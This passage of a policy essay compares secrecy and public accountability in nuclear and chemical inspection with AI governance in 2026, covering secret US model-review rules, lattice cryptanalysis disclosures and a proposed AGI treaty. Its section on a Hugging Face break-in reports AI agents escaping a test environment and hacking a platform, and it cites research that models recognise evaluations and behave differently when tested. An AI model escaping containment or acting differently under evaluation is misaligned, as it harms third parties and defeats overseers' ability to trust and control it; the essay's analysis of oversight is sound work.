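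Whether this would have worked depended on how often inspectors came, how much warning they gave and where they could go. The abstract of Richter's published *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* lists prior notice and limited authority among the weaknesses. According to the abstract, only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. Richter therefore had not inspected Iraq in that period, and presumably knew the country from files and colleagues. That was enough to judge what the procedures could detect, but it was weaker support for his claim, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *No more safeguards?*, that Iraq's intention to develop nuclear weapons was "obvious".

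That November two inspectors went back and found all 39 French fuel assemblies. Gruemm, who ran the safeguards department, reported no evidence that Iraq had broken its agreement. The inspection dispelled the suspicion that Iraq had taken the fuel, but it could not resolve Richter's concern about plutonium, because the reactor had never run and so had not made any.

The discoveries of 1991 mostly support Richter. Besides the hidden enrichment programme, inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly irradiated uranium in an older reactor at Tuwaitha and separated a few grams of plutonium, which was the method Richter had described, on a tiny scale. But grams are much easier to hide than kilograms. Iraq also did most of its secret enrichment work after the Israeli raid, so that programme is weaker evidence of what Iraq intended in June 1981. Nobody can test Eklund's claim about Osirak itself.

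Resigning saved Richter from dismissal but did not end his duty of confidentiality. Much of his argument needed no confidential information because the inspection rules were public. His earlier conduct is harder to defend. A year before the raid, he had sent the American mission to the IAEA a report warning that Iraq planned to build a nuclear weapon, according to JTA's *Likelihood emerges State Dept. may never report on review of U.S. arms*. An inspector who reports privately to his own government gives it an advantage over other governments and leaves nobody able to correct him. At the Senate hearing, by contrast, the IAEA could reply, and the Foreign Relations Committee printed the agency's comments in the hearing record, *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981).

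### The Douma leaks

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive against the rebel-held town of Douma, dozens of people died in an apartment building. A yellow gas cylinder lay on its roof, and another on a bed in a nearby building. The United States, Britain and France blamed the government and bombed Syria a week later.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent a Fact-Finding Mission. The mission could decide whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. On 1 March 2019 it reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used one, and said the chemical was probably chlorine gas.

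In May a website run by British academics sceptical of the attack published a 15-page assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than to have fallen from an aircraft, which implied that rebels had staged the scene. In October Brendan Whelan, an inspector who had left the OPCW in 2018, presented his own evidence to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks published an internal email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December. Four of these first six documents were about the preparation of the mission's interim report, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*.

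Whelan had been the main author of a draft of more than 100 pages. The OPCW published a 34-page interim report in July 2018 and held back the rest for further analysis. His main objection was that both the interim and the final report left out the advice of German military toxicologists, whom the OPCW had consulted in June 2018. They thought the deaths did not fit chlorine. The victims seemed to have collapsed at once, in piles, without trying to escape, and had foamed heavily at the mouth. Maté (2026), in *Highly protected OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons*, describes this advice in detail, though he has campaigned for the dissenters for years. Whelan also argued that the amounts of certain chlorinated chemicals at the scene were no higher than in the natural environment.

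### Whether the dissenters were right

Member states had created a separate OPCW team to identify perpetrators in Syria. In January 2023, that team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people. The OPCW (2023) published the team's reasoning at length, including a direct reply to Henderson.

He had assumed that a helicopter would drop a cylinder from at least 500 metres. At that height the cylinder should have gone right through the first building's roof, but it had not. Ignoring air resistance, an object's speed on impact is √(2 × gravity × height), so

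√(2 × 9.8 × 500) ≈ 99 metres per second

√(2 × 9.8 × 175) ≈ 59 metres per second

The team's experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, including air resistance, and found that a drop from about 175 metres matched the damage. Such a drop carries about a third of the energy of one from Henderson's minimum height. He had given no reason for that minimum, so his calculation was evidence only against a high drop.

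He had also found no way for the second cylinder to fit through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The team estimated that the cylinder and its metal frame were 167.5 centimetres long and that the hole was 166 centimetres long. But the impact had crushed the frame's fins, shortening the cylinder and frame to about 150 centimetres.

The chemical evidence for chlorine gas is also strong. Wood from both buildings contained bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, two compounds that no single chemical other than chlorine gas produces together. To fake this, somebody would have had to treat the wood with acid and bleach in separate stages, using chemistry that few scientists knew in 2018. The two compounds together are better evidence than the amount of trichlorophenol alone, which is what Whelan's point was about.

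The disagreement over the symptoms is less settled. The team gave a new toxicologist anonymised accounts from 55 people, and the toxicologist found them consistent with a rapid release of chlorine at a high dose. The team estimated the concentration at 1,000 parts per million or more, and 400 can kill within minutes. Maté objects that the toxicologist assessed only selected accounts and that nobody answered the Germans' earlier opinion. The team did discuss the foam, which it attributed to chlorine reacting with moisture in the body. But outsiders cannot compare the two opinions properly, because the OPCW has not published the Germans' opinion and did not name the new toxicologist.

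Syria never let the team visit, and in 2021 it reported that the cylinders it had been storing had been destroyed. Even so, the evidence for a chlorine attack is now much stronger than the evidence for a staged one. The OPCW should still have mentioned the German opinion in 2019 and explained why it reached a different conclusion.

The OPCW had some good reasons for secrecy. People who knew about the attack had faced threats, so witnesses needed anonymity. The OPCW had also seen how a fragment of a secret file could mislead people. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister quoted a confidential laboratory report to suggest that a different chemical had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The OPCW explained a few days later that the chemical came from a control sample. Neither reason required hiding a medical opinion about symptoms visible in public videos.

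### Whether they had a lawful route

Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said Henderson's paper was not in the 2019 report because it "pointed at possible attribution", according to SABC News. This explanation is weak, since experts commissioned by the mission had also studied the cylinders and calculated minimum drop heights. But the OPCW did tell Henderson to pass his paper to the new team. That was a lawful route, though the team did not answer the paper publicly until 2023.

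Henderson did more than write a dissenting paper. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), he engaged university professors after the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders, and he gave them a USB drive of documents classified "Highly Protected", the OPCW's most secret category. If that account is accurate, he broke the rules whatever the merits of his calculations.

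Whelan could object internally while he worked there. In 2018 he protested by email that an interim report had been rewritten, and managers withdrew the rewritten version. He then confirmed in writing that he agreed with the version they published.

After he left, Whelan had almost nowhere to take his concerns. Whelan (2026) says he wrote to Arias in March 2019 and later offered to fly to the Netherlands for a private meeting. Arias's office suggested he write again. In June Arias replied, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. When Whelan asked two former colleagues in August to take up the German opinion, the chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan learned of that message only because the OPCW later submitted it in a legal case. His account is partisan, but the OPCW's 2020 report confirms that he wrote to Arias and contacted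 staff, and cites both as signs that he wanted to keep influencing the investigation.

Arias started the inquiry, which lasted from July 2019 to February 2020, and put his deputy, Odette Melono, in charge. In her *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (2020), Melono said that two external investigators had assisted her. They interviewed 29 people, but Henderson refused to take part and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW rejected. The investigators found too little evidence that either man had sent Henderson's paper to the website, but concluded that both had shown secret material to people with no need to see it.

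Arias told member states that the two inspectors were "not whistleblowers" and that their conclusions were wrong. An inquiry into who had disclosed documents could not establish that their conclusions were wrong, and Arias was defending a report issued under his own authority. The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from future employment there.

He appealed to the International Labour Organisation's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. In late 2025 it set aside the decisions against him and awarded him €20,000 in damages. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, it found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) pointed out that the tribunal had not ruled on whether the Douma attack was staged, though supporters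 treated the ruling as proof that it was.

### The Confidentiality Annex and staff secrecy

Whelan and Henderson were accused of breaking OPCW rules that come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Under the annex, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the convention.

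The annex is more open than the IAEA's paragraph 5 in two ways. The OPCW must routinely give member states each other's declarations, and it may release any information if the state concerned expressly consents. The OPCW (2017) adds in its confidentiality policy that a state may not use secrecy to conceal a violation.

The annex lets staff see secret information only if they need it for their work, and a government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see its information. If an employee seriously breaches these rules, the Director-General can waive their legal immunity, which would let a national court try them.

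The annex also created a commission to settle disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. Member states appoint its members, and the first twenty served two-year terms, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting* (1997). The commission could hear a government's complaint about leaked secrets, but not an inspector's complaint that the OPCW was hiding a scientific disagreement.

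| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| After an employee leaves | The duty of silence continues | The duty continues; a signed secrecy agreement lasts five more years |
| Penalties | Left to internal rules | The Director-General must impose discipline and may waive immunity |
| A state's complaint about a leak | No special commission in the safeguards texts | The Director-General must investigate; the commission can hear a dispute |
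| Staff appeals against punishment | International Labour Organisation tribunal | The same tribunal |
| Protection for reporting wrongdoing | None in the Statute's secrecy article or Article 15 of the Additional Protocol | None in the annex |

Any protection against retaliation therefore has to come from internal staff rules. Even good rules might not have helped Whelan, because they usually cover fraud or misconduct, and managers can describe a complaint like his as an ordinary scientific disagreement. He needed a reviewer who was cleared to read the secret file, did not answer to Arias, and could tell member states that experts had disagreed and why. After the 2020 inquiry, the OPCW instead announced more confidentiality training, annual declarations by staff that they understood their duties, and a review of whether to add secrecy obligations.

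## Secret and published findings about AI in 2026

Advanced AI has no equivalent of the IAEA or the OPCW. The company that builds a model, sometimes along with a government that has tested it, knows most about what the model can do and decides how much to tell everyone else. In 2026 the American government kept even the rules of its testing secret, while companies published some of their findings in great detail.

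### Secret rules for early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The government helps choose those partners, who are meant to use their early access partly to protect critical infrastructure.

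The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licence without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group, and in July the administration cleared the model for broad release.

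*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, described the result as voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called it de facto licensing in an interview with Semafor.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went over the finished version with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. A few details leaked anyway, including a clause that the framework does not restrict open models once a developer has released them (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

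It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. The IAEA keeps its inspection plans confidential for a similar reason. That reason doesn't apply to the rules about who decides, how long a review takes or what a company can do if it disagrees. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit quoted by Fortune (2026), objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The IAEA keeps most of its findings secret, but anyone can read INFCIRC/153, which sets out what inspectors are entitled to do.

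In October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's (2026) Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, which tests models itself. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

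Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, in which he imagined a president secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a model and refusing it to the Democrats. He offered no evidence that this had happened. But the government had not published its criteria for choosing partners, so outsiders could not rule it out.

### Sixty pages withheld

Americans can at least go to court to seek the Trump administration's secret rules for releasing AI models. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the rules under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request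 to the most important records.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of those records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September. The refusal came with an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised. It lists 30 records with 60 pages in total:

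- The framework itself takes up seven pages and has the date 31 July. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege that protects internal advice and presidential communications.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, from May, was the only record the government offered on its legal authority. It withheld the draft as privileged.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify the trusted partners cleared for early access. The government said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists, and cited commercial secrecy as well as national security.

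The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly good, because thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to work out where to steal it. The privilege claim over the framework looks weaker, since officials had finished it and reviewed it with companies. Withholding the draft order is also hard to accept as a response to a question about legal authority, because the public order cites only the Constitution and the laws in general, and citizens can't tell which law the government thinks it is using.

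Even so, they learned from the index that a seven-page framework exists, when officials finished it, and why officials withheld it. A federal judge can also read the records in private and order their release. Nobody outside government has a comparable right to challenge the IAEA's refusal to release a safeguards file.

### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a confidentiality clause that resembles those in nuclear safeguards agreements. Article 78 requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and national security. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. INFCIRC/153 likewise limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs.

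A code of practice from 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on the risks of each model. They publish summaries of these documents only as far as needed to assess or reduce those risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. Each company writes its own summaries, whereas the IAEA's staff write the public Safeguards Statement.

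California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. If they black out a passage, they must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers at least learn that something is missing.

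Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts both kinds of report from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents without identifying the companies. A citizen could then learn that several serious incidents had occurred but not whose models had caused them, much as readers of the IAEA's published pages learn that "some states" caused difficulties.

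### The lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results that its unreleased Claude models had found about lattice cryptography. This method hides a secret in a grid with very many dimensions, which is easy to navigate with the right key and extremely hard without it. Two American standards designed to withstand future quantum computers, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with a special algebraic structure. The main result was a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

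Its importance lies in how the cost of an attack grows. Let n be the size of each structured component of the lattice, and keep the number of components fixed. The new attack then takes roughly

n^(c × log₂ n) = 2^(c × (log₂ n)²) steps

where c is a constant. Cryptographers had expected the exponent to grow roughly in proportion to n, so that doubling n from 256 to 512 would double it. In the new attack the exponent rises only from 64c to 81c, or by about 27 percent.

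The actual standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. The constant also matters a lot. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Anthropic had shown the results to several CIRG members on 16 November.

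An outsider could check much of this. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) reported that Anthropic had verified its results in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Anyone with the files can run the same check without trusting Anthropic, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims in English. Lean also can't show what resources an attack on a real system would require, but readers could compare CIRG's estimate with other experts' work. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, used the published papers to explain why the attack did not threaten the standards in use. On 3 December, NIST, the US standards agency, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

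Anthropic's negative findings are harder to check. The company told CIRG that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the models searched. CIRG urged AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. Heinonen made a similar complaint about the scores missing from the IAEA's annual report.

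### The weaknesses without a name

Five days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about different discoveries. While testing unreleased models in recent months, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, their methods, or the exact dates of discovery. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

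| | Lattice results, 30 November | Other weaknesses, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Structured lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Not named |
| Method and proof | Published, with proofs that a computer can check | Withheld |
| Experts who vouched for the result | CIRG and others, with reasons | American and British officials, without the mathematics |
| Practical danger | Outsiders can estimate it from the papers | The public has only assurances that it is not immediate |

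The American government had already warned of the discoveries on 2 December, in two notices that were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off, or if it mainly concerns a few sensitive networks, but a reader who doesn't know the algorithm can't tell which explanation is right.

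Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency's confirmation is stronger evidence than the companies' claims because it has its own cryptographers and no AI model to promote. But the United States had briefed the agency, and the public can't see whether it tested the mathematics itself. Readers of the IAEA's 2011 annex on Iran similarly struggled to tell how independent its sources were.

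The companies had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. That is also decent evidence, since they would hardly take on so much work for a discovery they thought trivial. Two separate discoveries also make a simple mistake less likely, although outsiders can't check how separate they were.

There is a strong reason to withhold the methods. The lattice attack takes far too much computation for anyone to use, so publishing it mainly helps people who want to design safer systems. But a practical attack on cryptography in everyday use could help criminals and foreign intelligence services as soon as it appeared, while banks, hospitals and governments would need years to replace that cryptography. These institutions already know what to do, because the companies and the NSA advise them to adopt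 post-quantum standards that don't share the weaknesses.

Withholding the algorithm's name is more debatable. The name alone might be a valuable clue to other laboratories, which could use their own models to study the algorithm. But an organisation with thousands of systems would like to know which to replace first. The Rupture Brief noted that Bitcoin's owners can't tell whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind its signatures is affected.

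Secrecy also gives the American government an advantage. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could use the weaknesses until others replace the affected systems. There is no sign in the announcements that it is doing so, and the faster switch it has publicly called for would shorten any such opportunity. But if it were, foreign governments and American voters would probably not know.

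The companies did not say when they would publish the methods. The danger will fall as organisations switch encryption but won't disappear, because an attacker may have stored old encrypted messages to read later. The companies could have posted a digital fingerprint of their sealed papers, which would reveal nothing now and let readers confirm later that nobody had changed them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

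In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI announced the breach later that month. On 4 August Hugging Face published its own analysis, which counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). As the victim, Hugging Face had its own evidence, so the public didn't have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

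An investigator could use the victim's logs to find out what the agents did to its computers, but would learn much less about why they did it without OpenAI's records of the test. A private organisation has no power to demand those records. It also can't rerun the test because, according to Fortune, a secret, unreleased model was partly responsible.

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure is no longer an adequate remedy once models can recognise an evaluation and adjust to it, because overseers with every record may still not know how the model behaves outside the evaluation. Rost presents the wider pattern as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six cases.

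California's law might have required OpenAI to report the incident. Under the law, a critical safety incident includes a case where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in met every part of that definition, and even if it did, OpenAI's report would have gone to the state in confidence. A lawsuit is a more promising way to make information public. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, and a court can order a company to hand over documents, although it can also keep them sealed.

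## How an international AGI authority could answer to the public

No international body can yet inspect, license or stop the most advanced AI projects. Most proposals for one aim to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, or the more capable systems that might follow it. Such an AGI authority would learn things about companies and governments that outsiders could not find out for themselves. How far it could answer to the public depends partly on what kinds of secrets it would hold.

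### What the authority would hold

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. They make transparency harder for an AGI authority than for a nuclear one. Publishing the size of a uranium stock doesn't give anyone the uranium, but once a model's weights are published, anyone with enough computers can run the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

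The authority would hold much else besides weights, and only some of it would be dangerous to release.

| Held by the authority | Dangerous to publish | Only commercially valuable | Only embarrassing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and methods | Weights of a model that can help make a weapon; training methods that evade the limits | Weights and code of an ordinary product | The fact that a developer broke the rules on methods |
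| Capability results | Prompts and answers that show how to carry out an attack | Scores that put one company behind another | A failed test that the developer kept quiet about |
| Security flaws | A flaw that attackers can still use | The cost of repairing it | A repaired flaw that the owner had ignored for a year |
| Data-centre records | Floor plans and guard arrangements | Customers and spare capacity | Chips that a government declared late |
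| Intelligence | Anything that identifies a source | A supplier's sales records | A tip that proved false |

This sorting is an inference from the nuclear and chemical cases and is not part of any published proposal. The IAEA's agreements protect all three kinds of information in much the same way.

Some items would also move between the public and confidential columns. A security flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has repaired it. A capability result can be dangerous even without the details, because other laboratories learn from it that the capability is possible. In their joint statement of 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms in which their models had found weaknesses.

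Disclosing the locations of data centres involves a trade-off between transparency and security. A list of every large cluster of AI chips would help inspectors find hidden ones, but it would also show an enemy what to bomb. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but that may also be enough to help an enemy attack. If no level of monitoring satisfies both sides, they don't sign an agreement.

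### A treaty run by two governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for an international AGI authority in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt, possibly for decades, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not yet exist.

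The proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit slightly below what some leading models of 2025 had used. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to give the authority's technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could demand copies of the model, including the finished version. Governments would register the location and serial numbers of all clusters of AI chips worth more than about $500,000 at 2025 prices.

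An executive council would oversee the technical body and appoint its Director-General, whom it could also recall. Scher and colleagues modelled the council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board has 35 members and the council would start with two, the United States and China, each with a veto.

The technical body would have to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. The precedent cited for this rule is paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for nuclear safeguards agreements. But the body would also have to give the United States and China all the information relevant to compliance that it received or produced, without filtering it.

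Governments outside the council would see much less. The council could invite selected states to its discussions and give them the sensitive information they needed to take part. The technical body could give members a summary of its tests on models. Every member could attend a review conference every three years, but only the council could amend the treaty. The treaty's article on information does not mention legislators, courts or journalists.

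Citizens would learn something if a state sabotaged or attacked another country's AI project, which the treaty allows as a last resort. The attacking state would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it would stop. It would not have to publish any evidence that the target was breaking the rules, which is a serious omission given the forged Niger letters. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

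The Director-General could also release detailed information if this might reduce the chance of human extinction. On paper, this power is broader than any in the IAEA's safeguards agreements, because it does not depend on the consent of the state concerned. But the Director-General would not have to use it, and one who did so against the wishes of Washington or Beijing could face a veto and would risk dismissal. Scher and colleagues note that the secrecy clause in the IAEA's Statute has not stopped the agency from publishing regular, detailed reports. However, those reports mainly cover countries such as Iran, and even they are restricted until the Board releases them.

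The arrangement does have one strong check. China would see all the evidence about American projects and the United States would see all the evidence about Chinese ones, so neither could easily hide a violation that inspectors had found. The check fails when both governments want to keep the same thing secret. For example, the technical body could exempt a training run from the ban if the Director-General considered it safe and neither council member objected, and the article that allows these exemptions does not require anyone to publish them. The parties to the Iran nuclear deal also kept their exemptions secret at first.

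The whistleblower rules are more generous than those of the IAEA and the OPCW. They cover employees, contractors, officials and researchers who report violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of extinction. They void any contract that would silence these people, and they oblige governments to offer them asylum. But the rules only protect people who report to the authority or a member government, so someone who went to a newspaper would not be protected. It is also unclear whether the rules would cover an inspector who thought the authority's public conclusion was misleading.

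The treaty text contains a conflict here too. The technical body must protect a whistleblower's identity but must also pass on everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported hidden chips in China, the technical body would have to break one of these rules. Scher and colleagues could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts whistleblowers' identities from the duty to share.

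### Proposals with fewer secrets at the centre

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would mainly check national regulators. Governments would test models and audit data centres in their own territory, and the agency would monitor whether each government's system met a common standard. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

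Under this plan, most of the dangerous material could stay with the national regulators. The agency's most important finding would be whether a country's system deserved a certificate, which it could announce without revealing anything about a model. Legislators could question their own regulator directly. But the agency would be one step further from the evidence, and a citizen of one country would have to trust another country's regulator. These are inferences, since Belfield mostly discusses how governments can reassure each other.

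*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, a worldwide chip registry, and controls on chip production and exports. The system would measure computing power because tests for dangerous capabilities miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. An authority of this type might never need to hold a model's weights, and it could publish the number of chips in each country without giving their addresses.

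### What a clean test result means

Rost argues that the nuclear model doesn't work well for AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure enrichment and detect traces of material, and they don't need to be as capable as the people they inspect. Testing an AI model can show that it has a particular capability but can't prove that it doesn't.

A simple calculation shows part of the problem. Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a dangerous task n times and it fails every time. If the true chance of success is p, a run of n failures has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 percent gives the highest value of p that the test leaves reasonably open:

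(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 failures, the model might still succeed 0.3 percent of the time. Over a million attempts by users, that would be 3,000 successes.

Even this modest assurance assumes that the testers' requests resemble those of real attackers and that the model behaves normally during the test. Either assumption could be wrong. Rost cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80 percent accuracy. Scher and colleagues point out that someone may later find a better way to prompt an old model, which would then score much higher on a test it had failed.

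Rost slightly overstates the contrast with nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors also cannot prove that a country has no secret enrichment plant. They missed Iraq's programme in the 1980s, and even the IAEA's broader conclusion is not such proof. The difference is greatest for declared items, because a model may act differently when someone is testing it, whereas an inspector's presence does not change the weight of uranium.

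AI inspectors can measure chips and arithmetic operations, which is why Scher and colleagues put their limits there. But an operation is a less stable unit than a kilogram. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a run at their limit would achieve what now takes

10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations

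or 27 times as many. They would ban the research behind this trend, so the limit would lose its meaning more slowly if the ban worked. The 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in a significant quantity will be worth the same to a bomb maker in three years.

A further inference is that the authority could reasonably publish some conclusions with little explanation, while others would need more. "No declared run exceeded the limit" is similar to saying that a fuel plant's accounts balance. Readers would learn almost nothing from "We found no dangerous capability" unless they also knew what the testers looked for, how long they tried, what access they had and when they did the tests. Many people would take it as a promise that the model is safe.

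Buchanan and Keohane (2006) give the more general argument in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They ask when an international institution deserves support even though it is not democratic and people disagree about what it should do. Part of their answer is that outsiders must be able to judge whether the institution is doing its job. Its staff control most of the relevant information, so it must give independent experts and campaign groups reliable information in a form they can use, without undue effort or expense. Outsiders must also be able to contest the terms of accountability, including who answers to whom and by what standard.

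On this view, an AGI authority could not satisfy the public by answering only to two governments, however thoroughly they questioned it. Buchanan and Keohane were not writing about files that could help someone attack a city, so applying their test to such files is an inference. The test requires the authority to disclose enough about the work behind a conclusion for a competent critic to say why it might be wrong. It does not seem to require publishing weights or attack methods.

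### A warhead test that reveals nothing

Inspectors can also reduce the conflict by collecting fewer secrets. Research on nuclear disarmament provides an example. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead must prove that it is presenting a real one, but a detailed scan would reveal the warhead's design.

The usual answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that neither side finds this device easy to trust, because the host fears that it leaks secrets and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it. The paper's alternative is based on zero-knowledge proofs, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

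*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) describes a practical version. A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a bank of detectors. Each detector is a tube in which neutrons create bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so the pattern of bubble counts would reveal its design. To prevent this, the host secretly puts enough bubbles in each detector beforehand that a genuine warhead will always bring the total to an agreed figure. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) used a total of 5,000.

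Suppose a genuine warhead would add 1,800 bubbles at one position and 700 at another. The host preloads 3,200 in one detector and 4,300 in the other:

3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000

4,300 + 700 = 5,000

The inspector sees about 5,000 in both places and learns nothing about the design.

The counts vary at random, typically by the square root of the total, which is about 71. Now suppose a fake adds only 1,600 bubbles at the first position. The total is 4,800, or 200 short, and

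200 ÷ 71 ≈ 2.8

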